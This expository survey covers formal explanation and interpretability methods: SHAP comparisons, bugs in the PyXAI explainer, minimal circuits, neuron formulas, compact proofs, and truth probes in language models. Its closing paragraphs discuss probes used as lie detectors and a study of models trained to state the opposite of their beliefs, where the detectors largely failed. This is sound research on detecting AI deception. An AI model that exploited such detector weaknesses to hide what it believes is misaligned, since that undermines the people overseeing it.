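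Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, giving both programs the same samples. They scored agreement on the five most important features from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). The average was 0.84 on a dataset of irises, 0.37 on the income data, 0.05 on an insurance dataset and 0 on MNIST. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation". That is fair for the larger datasets but not for the iris dataset, although agreement is easy there because it has only four features.

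The comparison shows that the choice of game greatly affects the ranking in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking is more useful. On MNIST, the sample may partly explain the difference. A few pixels can be enough to separate one image from every sampled image of another digit, and those pixels might change with a different sample.

The sample-based version, nuSHAP, is fast enough to be practical, taking between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per instance on the tabular data and 49 seconds on MNIST. SHAP was faster on the smallest datasets but took up to 28 seconds on the other tabular datasets and 281 seconds on MNIST.

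### Bugs in the logical tools

*PyXAI*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, presents a Python library that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. PyXAI's *FAQ* contrasts the library with SHAP and LIME and calls its explanations "correct", meaning they reflect the model's exact behaviour. In 2025 Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this claim in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*. They reported that some abductive explanations were not sufficient and many more were not minimal.

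In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers admitted one bug, which affected random forests when the trees' votes were tied. Suppose a forest of four trees treats a 2–2 vote as a no, but the explainer treats it as a yes. The explainer may then "prove" that some features guarantee a yes, although some inputs with those features produce a tie and get a no. The developers fixed the bug and said such cases did not look frequent.

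They attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. In their example, a forest approves a medication for patients who are over 5 and either at most 30 or without a certain vaccine. A 25-year-old without the vaccine is approved. If explanations can use only the patient's exact feature values, the single abductive explanation is "aged 25". PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions in the trees and finds two, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and not vaccinated". By the critics' standard, the second isn't minimal because it mentions the vaccine when age alone is enough.

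The developers have a good case. A doctor who knows that children shouldn't take the medication would accept "aged 25" but object to "over 5". Explanations of this kind need domain constraints, such as the rule that anyone over 30 is also over 5. According to PyXAI, two wrong contrastive explanations in the bug report disappear when the program takes these constraints into account, "as it should be". The algorithm is therefore not at fault, but a user who leaves the constraints out can still get a wrong explanation from a tool that is supposed to give correct ones.

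Later entries in PyXAI's *Release Notes* list more fixes, including one for the handling of discrete feature values in models from the LightGBM library and another for prediction errors that followed a change to XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees. If the explainer's copy of a model makes different predictions from the model itself, a correct proof about the copy may not hold for the model. Checking the solver's proof wouldn't reveal this, because that proof starts from the formula.

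One remedy is to verify the explainer. In 2023 Aurélie Hurault and Marques-Silva used the proof assistant Coq to prove that explanation algorithms for monotonic classifiers are correct, and extracted a working program from the proofs. Monotonic classifiers are among the easiest to explain, and in his 2024 survey Marques-Silva left verifying explainers for other classifiers to future research.

Users can check some of this themselves by running the original classifier. Checking a contrastive explanation takes one run, on the changed input that the solver found. For an abductive explanation, users can keep the listed features fixed, give the others random values and see whether the class ever changes. If a buggy program returned {E} for Greg, one test in eight would expose the error. An explanation that fails for one input in a billion would almost certainly pass a thousand tests, so users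 still have to trust the program to rule out exceptions that rare.

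## Can the same analysis describe what happens inside a network?

If the college used a neural network, Greg could ask which parts of the network, as well as which of his features, produced his admission. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a network's procedure from its weights and activations. The rules for attention heads and the RASP programs described earlier are examples.

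A network is a graph whose nodes are components, such as neurons, image filters or attention heads. A *circuit* is a part of this graph that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they *patch* the components outside it, replacing their activations with fixed values such as zero or an average. If the output stays the same or nearly the same, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

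This is close to a sufficient set, but of components instead of features, and ordinary patching tries only one combination of values for the components outside the circuit, not every combination.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why this matters with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
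- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The network combines all six components with ⊕ (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂. If we patch components with 0, several circuits give the same output, and they are minimal in different senses.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
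| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

The last two circuits suggest different mechanisms. One copies x₂, while the other computes x₁ ⊕ x₂ and then cancels x₁. The network contains both, so even a subset-minimal circuit may be only one of several correct accounts.

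Monotonicity also fails, since adding a component to a working circuit can break it. The circuit {v₁} works, but adding v₂ changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂. Removing one component at a time can therefore stop at {v₁, v₂, v₃}, although v₂ and v₃ could both be removed at once.

Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds again if the guarantee covers every combination of values that the patched components could take. Deletion then finds a subset-minimal circuit, as it does for abductive explanations. The hitting-set duality also holds again. A *blocking set* is a group of components whose activations can be altered to break every circuit that contains none of them. A smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest circuit.

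The stronger guarantee can make circuits longer. In the toy network, if the patched components can take their values in any combination, only v₆ can be removed, because changing any one of v₁ to v₅ flips the output.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit matches a network by running both on the same input and using a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. This resembles the earlier check that two classifiers are equivalent, but it covers only small changes to a given batch of images and allows the outputs to differ by a small amount.

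The experiments tested the method on image networks from the verification literature. The components were single neurons for MNIST and whole filters for CIFAR-10, traffic signs and TaxiNet, a dataset of runway images. The baseline used the same deletion algorithm but compared the circuit with the network only on sampled images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that are robust | Components (sampled / proved) | Seconds (sampled / proved) |
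|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction because the program removes a component only after a successful proof. The first column shows that most circuits that agreed with the network on the sampled images disagreed with it on inputs very close to those images. Fixing this required only one to three extra components on average, but took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit.

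A second experiment varied the patched values instead of the image. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages still matched the network when the patched components were set to other values they could reach.

These guarantees hold near particular images, so another batch of images may require a different circuit. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models, and they did not test any language models.

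### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

Even checking that a circuit matches the network on every input is hard. A network can encode a CNF formula, and an empty circuit that always outputs "no" matches that network exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Finding a smallest circuit adds a search over sets of components, as with smallest abductive explanations.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the problem and found that a large number are intractable, even for simple networks without attention. They also introduced quasi-minimal circuits, which take much less computation to find. We put the components in some order and use binary search to find a point at which removing one more breaks the circuit. For 1,000 components this takes about 10 checks, while trying to delete each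 component in turn takes 1,000. The resulting circuit may still contain many components that do nothing.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) avoids part of the search by giving each connection a number instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit. The numbers are easier to compute, but they don't identify a set of components that one could prove sufficient.

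*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that, for networks with feedback loops such as those in a brain, a question about the size of minimal circuits is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. But simulating such a network is already PSPACE-hard, so we can infer little from the result about networks without loops.

### Describing a neuron with a formula

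A circuit is a list of components, and researchers still have to work out what each one does. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes single neurons with propositional formulas whose variables are human concepts. For example, it describes one neuron in an image classifier as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The method needs images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. A neuron counts as active at the 0.5% of positions where its activation is highest. The program looks for the formula that best matches those positions, as measured by *intersection over union* (IoU). This is the number of positions where the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If the neuron is active at 100 positions, the formula is true at 150, and both hold at 50, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25.

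The program starts with single concepts and extends the ten best formulas at each step with AND, OR and NOT. For the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. The longer formulas corrected some misleading labels. A neuron whose best single concept was "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields.

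Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of these neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

An IoU of 0.099 is far from logical equivalence, but a neuron can score about this low even when it responds strongly only to the concept. If the concept covers 5% of all positions and the neuron's top 0.5% all lie inside it, the IoU is 0.1. The formula is then a necessary condition for strong activation but nowhere near a sufficient one.

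In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that formulas describing a neuron's highest activations leave out most of its behaviour. They divide the activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each.

The search might also have caused the low scores, because it keeps only a few candidates at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, tested this with an algorithm that finds the best formula of up to three concepts. It discards a partial formula only when an upper bound shows that no extension can beat the best formula found so far. The older search had missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. But the best formulas fitted only slightly better. In the first network, the average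 IoU for the affected neurons rose from 0.073 to 0.077. So the low scores come mostly from the available concepts, the limit on length and the neurons themselves.

One of their examples involves an unstated domain constraint. The older search described a neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the new one described it as "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas have the same IoU because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. A reader of the first formula would think somebody had observed the neuron staying off for such an image.

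The formulas can expose faults in a model. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One neuron made the network more likely to answer "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second. This network was less accurate when the neurons with the best-fitting formulas were active, because a neuron that a few words describe well has probably learned a shortcut. The image network was more accurate when such neurons were active.

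The method cannot find a concept that nobody has marked. One neuron seemed to detect vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for them, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method is mainly limited to neurons in convolutional networks because it needs marked pixels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a second model to mark the concepts, so users can add their own. A person still has to think of the missing concept, and the second model can make mistakes.

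### Proving accuracy by understanding the algorithm

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a whole model into a proof about all inputs. Their transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head and no other hidden layers. The 151 copies they trained from different random starts had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

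The head copies the numbers it attends to, and its weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, this gives 50 a share of 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If the other numbers are much smaller, 50 gets nearly all the attention.

One can prove the model's accuracy without knowing how it works, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A *compact* proof needs less computation because it uses that knowledge. For example, attention computes a weighted average, so if the model is right whenever the smaller numbers are identical, it is also right when they are mixed. With an allowance for the last position, where the model gives its answer, one only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

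| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum. Suppose one part of the model contributes either 0 or 10, and another part contributes 10 when the first contributes 0 and 0 when the first contributes 10. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives a lower bound of 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums.

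They tried the first two proof strategies in the table and 100 variants of the shorter kind, 102 in all. To measure understanding, they counted how many numbers one would still need to describe the model after accepting the interpretation behind a proof. Shorter proofs generally left fewer of these numbers. This relationship is partly unavoidable, since a proof has to do some computation for everything it doesn't assume. But the researchers also found that the parts of the proof they couldn't shorten seemed to be the parts they didn't understand.

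There is less evidence for the claim that compact proofs also provide understanding. One short proof bounds the route around the attention head without accounting for which number comes last, and it loses little accuracy, so the route hardly depends on that number. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

The main obstacle is small errors with no known pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is close to one simple pattern about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with this pattern loses some accuracy but still gives a useful bound. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would shorten the proof further, but it requires assuming that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, which makes the bound worthless even though the actual error is small. Gross and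 colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, which would make deep networks especially difficult.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a single dictionary of features for several layers. The proposed proof goes through the model layer by layer, treating each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and putting everything else into an error term. For a small language model that writes children's stories, this error is small enough for a useful bound within a single layer of neurons, but too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

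The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on that error. Using only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. As with Jia and Rinard's networks, designing for verification probably helped more than a better proof of the original would have.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

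An interpretation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about the steps in between. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore compare the two step by step. They write the interpretation as a program that works with symbols, and define one function that reads symbols off the network's activations, much as a probe does, and another that turns symbols back into activations. They then require four things, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε on a random input:

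1. After any number of steps, the symbols read off the network match those in the program.
2. Each single step of the program matches the network's step when it starts from the network's own activations.
3. Replacing the network's first few steps with the program's leaves the output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the output unchanged.

The first condition is still needed when the second holds, because errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong for a different 5% of inputs, the program can go wrong on every input.

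Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether formulas with five variables and ten two-literal clauses are satisfiable. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. The first layer collects the two literals of each clause in one place. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons matter. Each responds to whether certain valuations satisfy the formula, and if any of these neurons is strongly active, the transformer outputs "satisfiable". So the transformer apparently tries the 32 possible valuations.

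They described these neurons in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron switches on if at least one valuation from a given list satisfies the formula. The other version uses a decision tree for each neuron. In the figures below, lower is better.

| Upper estimate of the error rate | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The 34 neurons' on/off states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The final answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

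The simple version describes the neurons less accurately but predicts the answer better, so someone who compared only the outputs would have preferred it.

Even the better account is incomplete. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced the real activations with the program's on/off values, they had to set each "on" neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold they used to read a neuron as on. Without this boost, the answer changed for up to 25% of formulas with the decision trees and up to 13.5% with the simple lists.

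The result also depends on which differences are ignored. The conditions were applied to a well-known account of a transformer that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The error rate was at most 0.03% when two internal states counted as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When the intermediate values were instead rounded to one decimal place, the error rate for one step was 100%.

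These error rates are statistical estimates for randomly generated inputs, so a rare kind of formula could still violate the conditions. Palumbo and colleagues also leave open what makes a program human-interpretable, which they consider subjective and hard to formalise.

### A missing row of a truth table

Looking inside a network can help show whether it has learned a rule or only relies on similar examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours, so it is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The truth table for this rule has eight rows, and Gray removed the training feedback for one of them.

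Suppose the hidden pattern is 101, whose correct result is 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 001, 111 and 100, all give 1. Copying the result of the most similar patterns therefore always fails, and Gray proves this for several standard methods.

The transformer could still learn the missing value indirectly. It predicted four steps in a row, using its own predictions as input, so a wrong value for 101 caused errors in later predictions that did receive feedback. Solving the corresponding equations confirmed that two steps contain enough information to determine the hidden values, while one step doesn't. With short training, 8 of 80 runs succeeded, and with longer training on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did.

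Gray then extracted the computation from two models that always got the hidden pattern right. A polynomial in the three inputs fitted their behaviour exactly and had the large interaction terms that XOR requires. But such a polynomial has eight coefficients, as many as the truth table has rows, so it can fit any Boolean function of three inputs. The fit confirms which function the models compute, but not how they compute it. Gray claims only that they compute XOR, not that this is the only possible circuit.

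In other tests, the neighbours' values were partly readable after the first layer. The XOR result was almost unreadable at that point but fully readable after the second layer. This suggests that the first layer gathers the neighbours' values and the second combines them. The experiment shows that a transformer can work out a missing row of a rule, but not how often large language models do so.

### What a proof adds to an interpretation

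A proof can show that an interpretation is complete for a stated behaviour. If a verifier certifies a circuit, nothing outside the circuit can change the output on the covered inputs by more than the tolerance.

The concepts have to come from outside the proof. The researchers already had "largest number" and "clause" because they had chosen tasks defined in those terms. For a language model, the concepts usually come from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

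In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how reliable such features are. In five families of language models, rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning often changed which features were most active. They then used a verifier to bound the difference between a layer of GPT-2 and its sparse replacement over a continuous region around each sentence. The difference was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Retraining one replacement with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%.

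Even then, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the region for only two or three of the 20 most active features. The model itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. The proofs also treat each layer separately, because the bounds are still too loose to combine into a proof about the whole model.

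A replacement can closely match a layer and still have wrong feature labels. Ladner and Althoff cite work in which sparse autoencoders scored about as well on automatic labelling tests when trained on networks with random weights as when trained on real models. They also warn that a faithful replacement may have too few features to represent something unsafe, so an auditor reading the list of active features would miss it.

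## Can a truth probe in a language model be read as a valuation?

Labels for a network's internal features are often unreliable, but logic provides a test for the label "true". If a pattern in a language model's activations marks statements as true, it should follow the logical rules for "not", "and" and "or".

To find such a pattern, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its activations, usually at the last token. They then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts each statement's label, true or false, from the activations. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations and convert it into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call the list of weights a *truth direction*. They hope to use such probes as lie detectors that show when a model outputs something it internally represents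 as false.

### What the truth tables require

A valuation of the simple statements settles the value of every compound built from them. Write v(p) for the probe's verdict on p, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe behaves like a valuation if

- v(¬p) = 1 − v(p)
- v(p ∧ q) = 1 exactly when v(p) = 1 and v(q) = 1
- v(p ∨ q) = 0 exactly when v(p) = 0 and v(q) = 0

If the probe outputs probabilities, the conditions are weaker:

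- P(¬p) = 1 − P(p)
- P(p ∧ q) is no larger than P(p) or P(q), and at least P(p) + P(q) − 1
- P(p ∨ q) = P(p) + P(q) − P(p ∧ q)

The probabilities of p and q don't determine the probability of their conjunction. If p and q each have probability 0.5, p ∧ q can have any probability from 0 (when q is the negation of p) to 0.5 (when p and q are equivalent).

Probabilities assigned to a set of statements are *coherent* if some probability measure could produce them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets at the corresponding odds guarantees a loss. A linear program can check coherence from the logical relations between the statements, so we don't need to know which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should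 still add to 1.

A probe can classify every simple statement correctly and still break these rules. Suppose it gives 0.9 to true simple statements and 0.2 to false ones, and scores a compound by averaging the scores of its two parts, regardless of the connective that joins them.

| Parts | Score of the compound | "p and q" should be | "p or q" should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.9 | true | true |
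| One true | 0.55 | false | true |
| Both false | 0.2 | false | false |

The probe gives "Paris is in France and Oslo is in Sweden" a score of 0.55, but gives "Oslo is in Sweden" only 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it therefore labels the false conjunction true even though it labels the second conjunct false.

### Finding a truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned the negation condition into a training method, contrast-consistent search. They ran a model on each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" attached and once with "No". They subtracted the average activation of each group, to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Then they trained a probe to output probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions that minimise

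(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could output 0.5 for everything without a penalty. With it, the penalty for doing so is 0.25, while the penalty for outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 is only 0.0025.

The probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues added wrong answers to the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe remained accurate.

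The negation condition can't determine which side is "true", because it still holds if we swap true and false everywhere. Burns and colleagues therefore scored whichever labelling did better. They note that conjunctions could in principle identify the true side, because the conjunction of two statements on opposite sides belongs on the false side.

More seriously, other features can satisfy the same condition. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give as examples being true in some other possible world and being believed by most Westerners. They credit *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) with a similar argument. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

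Adding conditions for "and" and "or" would not solve this. For n independent simple statements there are 2ⁿ valuations, and all of them obey the truth tables. A feature that means "true in the Sherlock Holmes stories" could pass every test of this kind.

### Negation, conjunction and disjunction

Probes trained with labels had trouble with negation too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter model and tested them on a topic left out of the training data. At the model's last layer, the probe correctly classified 82.6% of scientific statements but only 40.8% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 52.6%.

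A probe violates the negation condition whenever it classifies exactly one of a statement and its negation correctly. If the two test sets had matched one to one, the probe would therefore have assigned at least 41.8% of the statements the same label as their negations.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the fault lies more in the language model than in the probe. They tested eight Llama models with four kinds of probe: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network, and a "mass-mean" probe based on the model's average activations for true and for false statements. The statements covered animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish vocabulary. For each model, they chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

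They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they counted anything higher as successful generalisation. As a control, they trained probes on a model with random weights. Those probes scored only 0.50 to 0.58, while all four kinds of probe scored 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction by themselves.

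For negation, they trained on affirmative statements and tested on the negations of the same statements.

| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently across negation.

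For "and" and "or", the researchers trained the probes on all the simple statements, including negated ones, and tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by either word. With Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes generalised on every topic, though they did worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. The probes also worked on questions and answers. When the researchers kept only the trivia answers that a probe labelled true, accuracy rose from 55% to 64%.

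An AUROC above 0.5 is a much weaker requirement than satisfying the truth tables. The averaging probe above would get a perfect 1.0 on conjunctions, because true ones score 0.9 and false ones at most 0.55. It would also get 1.0 on disjunctions, where true ones score at least 0.55 and false ones 0.2. But it gives "p and q" and "p or q" the same score. Testing the truth tables would require fixing a cut-off and comparing the probe's classification of each compound with its classifications of the parts. Bao and colleagues report only how well the probes rank compounds.

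The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such statements. But from layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so it ranked false ones above true ones, as if the word "not" were missing. In the middle layers the problem disappeared. At layer 12, a direction that flips with negation still accounted for about as much of the difference between true and false statements as one that doesn't. Bao and colleagues probed the two versions of this model at layers 12 and 13, so a later layer might have given better results.

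Poulis and colleagues also tried sentences that list several cities and state how many of them are in a given country, for example that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. The truth value of such a five-city sentence is a Boolean function of five simple statements, like the cardinality constraints in a binarized network. A probe trained on two-city versions reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city ones, while a probe trained on five-city sentences reached 0.82. So the activations contain information about the answer, but along a different direction from the one that works for two cities.

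The truth direction depends even on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Asking whether a statement is true should not change its value in a valuation.

### Neither true nor false

A two-valued probe must label every statement true or false, including statements about things the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class, "neither". They invented names and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned. Their method, sAwMIL, trains one probe per class to separate it from the other two, then combines the three into probabilities. It uses every token instead of only the last.

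The researchers tested the three-class probe on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. It was more accurate than two-valued probes and transferred better to other topics. The two-valued probes often confidently labelled invented statements true or false, even when they were given a way to abstain. Pushing the activations along the three-class probe's "true" direction also raised the probability of the correct word relative to a random one, which suggests that the direction affects the model's output.

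Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the "true" and "false" directions are not opposites, and conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood on a single axis. The directions alone don't support that conclusion. For example, if true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), then truth has a single axis and unfamiliar names have another. The direction that best separates true statements from the other two groups is (1, −1), and for false statements it is (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles because each probe also has to exclude the invented statements. The "neither" probe might be detecting unfamiliar names, and the researchers say that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge.

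If a third value is real, the truth tables have to change. The logician Stephen Kleene's tables order the values from false to "neither" to true. A conjunction takes the lowest value among its parts, a disjunction takes the highest, and the negation of "neither" is "neither". So when p is "neither", "p or not p" is also "neither", although every two-valued valuation makes it true.

This doesn't work if "neither" means that the model lacks the information. Let p be the statement about Staakess and q an equally obscure statement about an invented medicine. Someone who knows nothing about either should still accept "p or not p", but not "p or q". Both sentences join two unknown parts with "or", so a truth table must give them the same value. A set of valuations would describe this kind of ignorance better, and Liu and Lorini use one for an auditor who doesn't know which classifier is in use.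 A statement is true if all the valuations make it true, false if all make it false, and unknown otherwise. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested only simple statements and their negations, which can't distinguish this account from Kleene's.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) extends the three-class probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P", in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the logic it uses, such a sentence has the same value as P unless x is false, in which case the sentence is neither true nor false. The probability that the sentence is true therefore can't exceed the probability that P is true. The probabilities count as coherent if they satisfy this inequality and three similar ones.

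For every model and topic, at most 0.21% of the tested pairs satisfied all four inequalities, but the violations were usually small. Making the probabilities coherent would typically require changing each one by about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. Some of this near-coherence probably comes from the training, since the researchers labelled the training sentences according to the same logic.

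### Whose failure is it?

When a probe breaks the truth tables, the problem may be in the probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements almost entirely failed to detect a model changing its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so there was a shared truth direction that the narrower training had missed. A similar problem affects probabilities taken from a model's output. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the sum of one model's probabilities for a statement and its negation deviated from 1 by 0.293 when they came from the model's first output token, but by 0.122 when the model stated them in words.

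The model may also handle connectives badly. To check this, one can ask the model directly about the compound sentences and repeat the probe's test on those it answers correctly. If the violations disappear, the model's handling of connectives probably caused them. If they remain, one can retrain the probe at other layers or on more varied sentences.

A third possibility is that the model has no definite belief for the probe to find. If so, violations should be concentrated among obscure or ambiguous statements. The results of Dies and colleagues fit this pattern, since violations were smallest for statements about cities and largest for statements about word meanings. But the probe may also be less accurate on harder topics, which would produce the same pattern.

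Passing the test is informative only if the compounds were not in the probe's training data, since otherwise the probe could have learned the truth tables from the labels. Even then, the probe might track a valuation other than the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore also require that the representation be accurate on facts the model should have learned, that it work the same way across topics, and that the model use it to produce its output. The last requirement can conflict with the others. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along their most general truth direction, the model's answers got slightly worse, while pushing along topic-specific directions improved them.

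*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, after checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The two activation probes had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".
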